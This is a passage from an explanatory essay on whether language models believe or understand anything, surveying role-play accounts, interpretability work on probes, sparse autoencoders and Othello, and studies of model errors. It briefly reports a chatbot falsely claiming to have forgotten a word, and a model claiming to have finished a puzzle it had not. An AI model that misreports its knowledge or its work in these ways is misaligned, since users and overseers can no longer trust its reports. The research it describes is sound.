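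Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote on Monday. This reply works well when behaviour is steady within a conversation, as it often is in a long coding task. It works much less well for a chatbot that reverses itself as soon as the user objects to its answer. Another drawback is that each believer would last for only one conversation.

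The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. The chatbot would then have a settled belief about the bridge and would be lying to either the resident or the mayor. This is possible, but an interpreter who allows for widespread lying can fit almost any beliefs to almost any answers. Testing the hypothesis requires some way to find out what the chatbot believes when it isn't trying to please anyone.

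### Playing a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain shifting behaviour differently. They suggest that a chatbot plays a character, such as a helpful assistant, and that the conversation so far determines which one. The model is a *simulator* that can produce many characters, or *simulacra*, and has no beliefs or goals of its own. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", so a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has not uncovered its true self.

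"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled every detail of the part in advance. Its example is a game of twenty questions, in which the user asks the chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something that fits every answer. But if the user has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well, because it had not been thinking of either. An interpreter who said halfway through that the chatbot had a particular object in mind would have been wrong, although nothing in a single run of the game would have shown it.

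Cappelen and Dever object that role-play requires more of a mind, not less, because an actor who plays someone answering a question needs a plan to play the part and beliefs about what the character would say. The objection would be decisive if Shanahan and colleagues meant "role-play" literally, but they use it as a metaphor for a process without intentions. An interpretationist can still ask why the character's beliefs and desires aren't real if they predict what the chatbot will say and do. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once the chatbot can send emails, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing a character who acts for itself begins to look "a little moot".

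Their account is also about base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Later training makes one character much more likely than the rest. A reasoning model can also write down its chosen object in hidden working before the first question, and can then stick to it as long as it can still read the note. How far the role-play view applies to a current chatbot therefore depends on how stable its character is under pressure, and Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on this.

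They conclude that it remains an open question whether language models have beliefs and desires. They expect the question to be easier for people who think a belief is an internal state with the right role in producing behaviour. Interpretationists have much less behaviour to interpret from a chatbot than from a person, whereas researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more completely than a person's brain.

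## What has been found inside language models?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the numbers inside a trained network to try to find out what procedure it follows. Their methods could help show whether a chatbot worked out its warning about a bridge or adapted it from a manual.

Beckmann and Queloz view understanding as a grasp of connections, and they sort the findings into three tiers on that basis. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as a name, a description and a photograph. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it connects things into facts and keeps track of them as they change. It has *principled* understanding if it replaces a store of separate facts with the rule that unites them.

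### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents a property of the text, such as being about bridges, by moving this point in a particular direction. Researchers use the word *feature* for either the direction or the property.

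A *probe* is a small, separate program that looks for a feature. Suppose a layer had only two activations, x₁ and x₂. A researcher records them for some texts about bridges and some about other things, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. It might settle on this formula:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 4

The probe classifies a text as being about bridges if the score is positive. Activations of 3 and 1 give a score of 1, so that text is classified as being about bridges, while activations of 1 and 2 give −4, so that text is not. If the probe also does well on new texts, the activations must carry information about whether a text is about bridges.

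But the network may not use the information a probe finds. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained on the board game Othello and, for comparison, probed an untrained network with random weights. Simple probes still correctly identified whether a square was empty, black or white more than 70% of the time, while always guessing "empty" would have been right 53% of the time. Even random calculations preserve some information about the moves fed into them, and a probe can recover it.

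Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A suitable program could still detect jet streams in the model's calculations, but nobody would say the model understood them.

Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change an activation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a condition for genuine representation from recent work by the philosophers Yetman and Williams. An internal state represents a thing only if it helps to cause the network's behaviour concerning that thing, and if the network's use of the state explains why the network succeeds. The second requirement is harder to establish, because changing almost any working part of a machine can disrupt its behaviour.

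### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Single units in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to convert each list of activations into a much longer list and then rebuild the original from it. The training penalises both bad reconstructions and the use of many entries at once, so most entries end up at zero. Ideally, each remaining entry stands for one feature.

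Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers tested it in three ways.

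*Sensitivity* is how reliably the feature responds when the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every one. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues call the language test a basic check and say that they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously, so Beckmann and Queloz claim more than the evidence supports when they describe the feature as responding reliably.

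*Specificity* is the degree to which the feature responds only to the bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Nearly all the strongest activations occurred on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the feature's name is misleading because the text that activates it usually has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues respond to this kind of objection that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does.

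To test the feature's causal effect, the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal value. Claude usually said it had no physical form when asked, but with the feature set this high, it said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour.

This intervention shows that the feature can control what Claude writes, but ten times the normal maximum is far outside ordinary use. A feature that only made words about the bridge more likely might also have had this effect. Another feature from the same study gives better evidence of a concept. It responded to mistakes in computer code, such as "rihgt" for "right", in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in English directions. When the researchers raised its activation, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they lowered it, Claude responded to code containing a real mistake with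 the result that the corrected code would have given. A feature that only made certain words more likely would not explain both effects.

Interventions can also help when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word is still in the conversation. Claude replied that it had forgotten, and a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers strengthened either this feature or one for openness and honesty, Claude revealed the word. They tested only one simple prompt, but the result shows how a researcher might find information that a model has but denies having.

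Researchers choose which features to present, and Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random units of the original network, and found the features significantly easier to interpret on average. But they reported only that the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 paper by Heap and others, which found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from networks with random weights. A feature that a person can name is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also test it by intervening on the network.

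### States of the world: a game of Othello

Players of Othello take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves records where each disc was placed, but not its current colour, which may have changed many times.

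Li and colleagues trained a small language model to continue such lists. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where a disc can be placed, and they didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. After the model had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

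They then probed the model for the state of the board. Simple probes of the kind described above did badly, but probes that could combine activations in more complicated ways got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of squares wrong on the network with random weights.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, which makes sense because both players follow the same rules. With the new labels, simple probes identified the contents of squares with up to 99.6% accuracy.

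In the main experiment, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations so that a probe would read one square differently, for instance as holding a black disc instead of a white one. This changed which moves would be legal. If the network used its internal board to choose moves, its predictions should fit the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves that the network predicted and legal ones that it missed.

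Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have memorised moves for them from its training games. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results with a simpler method, adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

This is strong evidence that the network represents the board, since the same internal state predicts the position, affects the moves and accounts for their legality. It is much stronger than the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the rules of Othello determine exactly how each intervention should change the moves.

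The network seems to use some shortcuts alongside its internal board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it sometimes arrived at the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. Late in the game, most squares are full, and a simpler rule may be enough to pick out the legal moves. But changing the internal board at that stage still changed the network's moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

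Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together inside the network, so a plot of them resembles the board. But Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid even when they probed a network with random weights, so the probing method may produce some of the resemblance. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this and say that nobody has yet shown how the network uses the arrangement.

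A matching structure also does not show what an internal state is about. The same pattern of 64 places, each in one of three states, could describe discs on a board, lamps on a panel or people in a theatre. A program generated the 20 million training games, so there was no physical board for the network to represent, and it seems to track positions in an abstract game. Whether a chatbot's internal states for "girder" are about actual girders depends on the causal links and history of selection that theories of grounding discuss.

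The original Othello network was tiny by today's standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test by training seven language models on Othello, including the more recent Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways. This shows that the result does not depend on one network design, but Othello, unlike a bridge, has fixed rules and no hidden information.

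### Principles: adding on a clock

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. This is an example of *modular addition*, which means adding the numbers, dividing by the size of the clock and keeping the remainder, so 9 + 5 = 14 becomes 2. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and co-authors trained a single-layer network to do such sums on a clock with 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13.

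A clock of this size has only 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised all the ones in its training data but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed change from memorising to generalising *grokking*.

Nanda and his co-authors found that the network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, as a clock does. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. This gives the correct remainder without division, because a full turn leads back to the start.

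A network can't turn a hand on a dial, so it uses coordinates. A point at angle *a* on a circle of radius 1 has the coordinates cos *a* and sin *a*. To add two angles, the network uses formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 9 and 5, this gives:

- cos: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

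The point with these coordinates is at 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

The network chooses an answer by scoring each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the calculated point. On the twelve-hour clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the neighbours would score more than 0.99, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably from the correct answer. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. If the twelve-hour clock had a second circle that turned five times as fast, 2 would still score 1 on it, but 1 and 3 would each score −0.87. The combined score for 2 would be 2, and no other number would score more than 1. The actual network used five speeds.

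Nanda and his co-authors checked this explanation at different stages of training. They switched off the rotation mechanism to see how well memorisation did alone, then switched off everything else to see how well rotation did alone. They found that the mechanism had formed gradually, but this did not show in the test scores until accuracy on new sums shot up. The network then lost its memorised answers, because the training also penalised large weights and so favoured a compact method.

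Without the penalty on large weights, the networks did not make this change. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has found the underlying rule. Another network, for example, learned to predict orbits accurately without finding the law of gravity.

The network began as something like LOOK-UP in the earlier example and became something like EQUATION. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because a single principle now unites all the sums and lets the network handle new ones. This seems too generous, since a mechanical clock also adds hours by rotation and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. The network learned its method through training, whereas an engineer designed the clock's, but the network cannot explain its method or use it for anything else. On Hills's list, it has at most the ability to draw similar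 conclusions from similar reasons, in one very narrow subject.

### Larger models and mixed mechanisms

Later work has found related mechanisms in general-purpose language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 2025 paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describes one of them. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced which features activate which others as Claude 3.5 models answer particular prompts. Beckmann and Queloz report that these researchers identified mechanisms for suggesting medical diagnoses, refusing unsafe requests and planning a poem. Another mechanism tracks the number of characters in a line of text, so that the model can predict when the line is about to end.

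These models are much closer to current systems than the Othello network is, although Anthropic has since released newer generations. The researchers' findings were also less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses several methods at once. One estimates the sum at around 92, another determines that it ends in 95, and another that its last digit is 5. Together they give the right answer, 95. The model also combines separate pathways when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The word "sport" makes several sports more likely, while the name favours basketball and suppresses the others.

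Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some apply general rules and others are shallow, and a good mechanism does not always determine the output. In 2025, researchers found part of a model that could correctly check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But other parts, which responded to whether the premises were plausible, could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that began "All apples are vegetations" than one with the same form and sensible premises.

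The mechanisms for reasoning and memorization may be partly separable. In 2025, Merullo and others removed from a model the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. If it had reasoned only by recalling similar passages, removing those weights should have damaged its reasoning too.

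In a July 2026 review of the field, Keller and Eisenmann report that language models contain mechanisms for multi-step symbolic reasoning, and that researchers are still far from explaining everything these models do. A mechanism that explains one answer may play no part in another, even when the questions look similar.

### Does this amount to understanding?

A defender of machine understanding can conclude that language models do more than match sequences of words. The Othello network meets several of the conditions that theories of meaning set. Its internal board affects its moves and explains why they are legal, and training kept the board because it helped. The board can also be wrong, as when the network treats a white disc as black. If understanding is this kind of organisation, machines already have some understanding, at least in narrow subjects.

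A critic can accept all of these experiments and still deny that machines understand. Searle could calculate the rotations for 9 and 5 on paper without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers. Interventions can show that an internal state does a certain job, but not that doing the job is enough for understanding. A critic who rejects Searle's argument could still object that the clearest results come from small networks that do one simple task, and that we can't assume a larger model used the best mechanism to produce a given answer.

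People use shortcuts too, so finding them in language models isn't enough to show that the models lack understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that explains more. They find little sign of such central control in language models. They conclude that whatever understanding the models have doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person who gave the same answers.

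The most informative experiment on the chatbot's bridge report would be to find the internal state that records the bearing as seized and change it to "free", while leaving the text of the inspection report as it was. If the chatbot then predicted that the crack would grow more slowly and withdrew its advice to close the bridge, but still described the railings and traffic as before, its warning would depend on something like Grimm's map of what affects what. If only the word "seized" disappeared from its reply, the explanation would probably be a form of words it had learned.

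## Do the errors of language models show a lack of understanding?

People who doubt that language models understand anything usually point to their mistakes, not their mechanisms. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, its lines didn't rhyme, and when asked to check them, it recognised this. The example comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. It suggests a simple argument:

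1. Nobody who understood rhyme schemes could fail in this way.
2. GPT-4o failed in this way.
3. So GPT-4o did not understand rhyme schemes.

Unlike Searle's argument, this one uses the machine's behaviour as evidence that it lacks understanding. Anyone can check the second premise by running the model, but the first is harder to defend because it rests on experience with people.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

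An examiner can't test every use of a concept, so she asks a few questions and trusts that a student who gets them right could answer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get the definition and all the examples wrong in the same way. But if language models misunderstand in ways that people never do, a model could pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

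"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts that they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and included the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but 100% on that scale means guessing, so the models gave the wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time.

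In another test, a model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent without being able to apply a concept.

These are high failure rates for models that can recite the definitions. It is less clear how people would have done. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people who understood the concepts would not fail in this way, but they support this with examples rather than scores from a human group. Some of the tasks also needed judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias.

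Mancoridis and colleagues also report an automatic test in which models wrote, answered and then marked their own questions. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked its answer wrong. They argue that any such conflict reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the marking. This assumes that every mistake is a misunderstanding, but many people who know what a third cousin is would still be confused by that question.

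The newest of the seven models dates from January 2025, so we can't infer from the figures how often the models of 2026 fail. The study's reasoning is less tied to its date, and it also weakens the argument from error. If models go wrong in different ways from people, a model's correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a student. A model's wrong answer is also weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, because we can infer that lack from a student's mistake only by knowing how students go wrong.

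### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can also do its own task almost perfectly and fail at a closely related one. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing what kept them on course. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance r between two masses:

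F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

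They then showed the network a small sample of the true forces and trained it to predict the rest. A network that already represented the forces should have done this well, but this one's predictions were poor. To see what law the predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, it produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, and the same search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions every time.

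Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, a board game that earlier experiments had used to show that a network can contain a representation of the board. They trained one network to report the whole board after a series of moves. Many of the boards it reported were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently tracked little more than what it needed to choose moves. But training on Othello games did help with new questions, so it gave networks some knowledge of the board, though incomplete. A transformer trained on games could learn to tell which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that earlier training.

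They also gave a smaller version of the force test to three large models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt called these numbers only "outcomes". In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who thought of gravity could solve the problem like this:

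- The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3.
- Multiplying it by the outcome gives about 0.0212, and other known points give the same number.
- At the last moment, the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66), so the squared distance is about 656.5.
- Dividing 0.0212 by 656.5 gives an outcome of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three can state Newton's law. This resembles the failures in the potemkin study, but the models also had to write out 450 values in one reply, which gave them many chances to make mistakes.

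A follow-up in 2026 changes what the original failure seems to show. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the first network had a blurred picture of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. With only two, a network can't fit a curve to the orbit. It has to work out something like

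next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × t²

where t is the time between positions and *a* is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues then used probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. A score of 1 means that a probe could recover them perfectly:

| Positions the network could use | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
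| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-memory network's method resembled Newton's, while the long-memory network's resembled Kepler's. So the failure did not come from a fixed limit of transformers. However, the Keplerian network made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. Training for accurate prediction may therefore lead a network away from the explanation a physicist wants.

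The comparison with Kepler also suggests a more careful conclusion than "no understanding". Kepler understood a lot about how planets move, but not why. Liu and colleagues' probes show a similar division in their networks, although they ran no interventions to confirm that the networks used the forces. Their networks were also small and specialised, so we can't infer from the result how the chatbots of 2026 would do on the 450-value test.

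### Competence, performance and the Tower of Hanoi

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Most English speakers struggle to understand "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped". The sentence follows ordinary rules of grammar, and with pencil and paper they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse escaped. They know the grammar but run out of working memory. A mistake is evidence of a gap in competence only if nothing else explains it.

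Much of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is about this distinction. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

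Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. With eight or more, it nearly always failed. The other models also failed every puzzle once it was hard enough. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

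In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the chatbot Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The clearest error was in a river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and marked the models wrong for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also gives a limit of five pairs for a boat of that size. Those results should be thrown out. But Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves, and it usually went wrong after about four.

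Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit, but eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. Some models did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Stopping early could explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk puzzle in which the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued making illegal moves and at move 63 claimed to have finished the puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves.

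The scores could collapse without the reasoning getting any worse, though. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and a single wrong move ruins the solution, it will solve the puzzle in 0.99³¹, or 73%, of attempts with five disks, in 8% with eight, and in about one attempt in 30,000 with ten. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves without a mistake would probably fail too. However, this doesn't explain why the models reasoned less about harder puzzles. A person who kept losing track would also write down the position after each move, and with eight disks the models had room to do the same, using about 250 tokens per move.

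Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. He takes this as proof that they understood the method. They may well have, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they could also have remembered it. A version of the puzzle with an unfamiliar rule would be a better test.

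Both sides' results are consistent with the models knowing the method but being unable to follow it reliably for long. That is a weakness in an assistant, but a much smaller one than Shojaee and colleagues claimed. There seem to be no published results on the same puzzles for 2026 models.

### Judging machines by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers who take care not to humanise language models can make the opposite mistake of holding them to human standards without good reason. One form of this bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call *auxiliary oversight*, is to overlook an unrelated obstacle that stops a competent model from succeeding. Another, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a method as incompetent only because people don't use it.

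Keller and Eisenmann describe a good example of an unrelated obstacle. Psychologists use stories in which someone is misled to test whether children can think about other people's beliefs. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still said the person would expect chocolate. The model seemed to have merely learned how such stories usually end. In 2025, however, Pi and others found that language models got many of Ullman's altered stories right if the text spelled out what followed from the change, for instance that someone can see what is in a transparent bag.

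This is better than excusing the error, because Pi and others identified an obstacle, removed it and showed that performance improved. Without such a test, a defender could explain away any failure by imagining some hidden obstacle. But the models still failed at first to infer that a person could see into a transparent bag, which even a small child can do. So the error seems to count against their understanding of transparent things, not of beliefs.

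The charge of chauvinism is convincing when a strange method works. Claude 3.5's mixture of methods for adding two numbers isn't bad just because it is unlike anything taught in school, and Block's Martians weren't unintelligent just because they thought differently from us. A strange method gives reason to doubt understanding when it fails in cases that someone who understood the subject could handle. The orbit network's five laws of gravity, for example, raise doubt because they give the wrong forces and change from one sample to the next, not because no physicist would think of them.

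### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The opposite problem is success without competence. Students who have seen the exam paper can get full marks without understanding the subject, and the training data of language models include an enormous number of exam papers. If the data include a test's questions, or close copies of them, researchers call this *contamination*. Millière and Buckner add that a model can exploit a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers.

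Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on standard stories about false beliefs and outdid them on tests of irony, but that these tests were probably in its training data. When other researchers wrote new tests, GPT-4 still did much better than chance but scored about ten percentage points below people. Memorisation may have inflated the original scores, but it can't account for all of the model's success.

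Comparing results across years can also reveal contamination. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Human competitors did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier. The models did worse, probably because some of the 2024 problems were in their training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, until then one of the main tests of programming ability. A model receives a report of a fault in real software, and automatic tests check its repair. According to a September 2026 page by the research organisation Epoch AI, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set, and found that the automatic tests rejected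 correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

Remembered repairs could therefore inflate a model's score on this benchmark, and tests that reject good repairs could lower it. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. If a test accepts only one of several correct repairs, a model that has seen the official repair has an advantage over one that works out its own, so the model with less understanding could get the better score.

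*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) suggests testing whether a model has remembered an answer by checking whether the answer is a near-copy of something in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders often have to rely on new questions instead.

### Which errors count

A slip in a long task is weak evidence of a lack of understanding if the model rarely makes such slips and can correct them. Failing an impossible puzzle or an unfair test is no evidence of a lack of understanding. If an error disappears once the model has a missing piece of information, it is evidence only against the model's grasp of that piece.

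An error is stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding if it persists when the model has all the information it needs and room to check its work. The same is true if the answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the names in a story, because someone who grasps how things are connected should know which details matter. Failing to apply an explanation to a new case also counts, since being able to do so is one of the abilities Hills describes. The potemkin results and the orbit network's laws of gravity are mainly failures of this kind. They are good evidence that those systems understood less than their best answers suggested.

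Evidence from models' errors goes out of date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the ARC Prize Foundation's best score for an AI model rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. This rise undermines the argument that models cannot do such puzzles because they lack understanding. Likewise, the failures of 2025 are evidence against understanding in the models that made them, but only weak evidence against it in later models.

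In the bridge example, a wrong figure for the crack's growth would matter little if the chatbot corrected it when given a calculator. It would matter much more if the chatbot blamed the seized bearing for the crack but then said freeing the bearing would not affect the girder, or if it changed its diagnosis when someone renamed the bridge.

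## How is foresight told apart from habit in animals and children?

Psychologists can't ask a raven or a two-year-old what it expects to happen tomorrow, so they have to judge its foresight by what it does. This is difficult because much useful behaviour involves no foresight. Some solitary wasps stock their nests with food for their young, but the routine is inborn, and a small change to the scene can disrupt the whole sequence. Habits can also work without foresight. The psychologist William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner and ended up in bed. Their habit of undressing in the bedroom was useful on most evenings, but they could follow it without thinking about the result.

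### The spoon test

In 1997, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that only humans are capable of *mental time travel*, which means reliving particular past events and imagining future ones. They drew on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that animals can't prepare for a need they don't feel now. A person who has just eaten a large dinner can still buy bread for breakfast. A well-fed animal may also put food aside, but on this hypothesis it does so only from instinct or because of something it wants at the moment.

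The memory researcher Endel Tulving suggested a test based on an Estonian story. A girl dreams about a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding, her favourite, because guests had to bring their own spoons. The next night she goes to bed holding a spoon. As *Children's mental time travel into the future* explains, Tulving thought that fetching the spoon showed she was thinking about the future, so researchers could look for similar actions in animals and young children. In a common version, a child finds a locked box in one room and later, in another room, chooses an object to take back. In a study described in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, four-year-olds chose the key but three-year-olds did not.

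Passing the spoon test doesn't refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The girl probably likes pudding at any time, so she may fetch the spoon because of a desire she already has. To test the hypothesis, researchers need an animal whose future need differs from its present one.

### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007, Raby and colleagues attempted this with western scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide food and return for it later. Eight jays spent nights in two compartments, always getting breakfast in one and never in the other. During this training they had only powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they had no chance to learn that storing food was useful. After the training, the researchers gave them whole food items one evening without warning.

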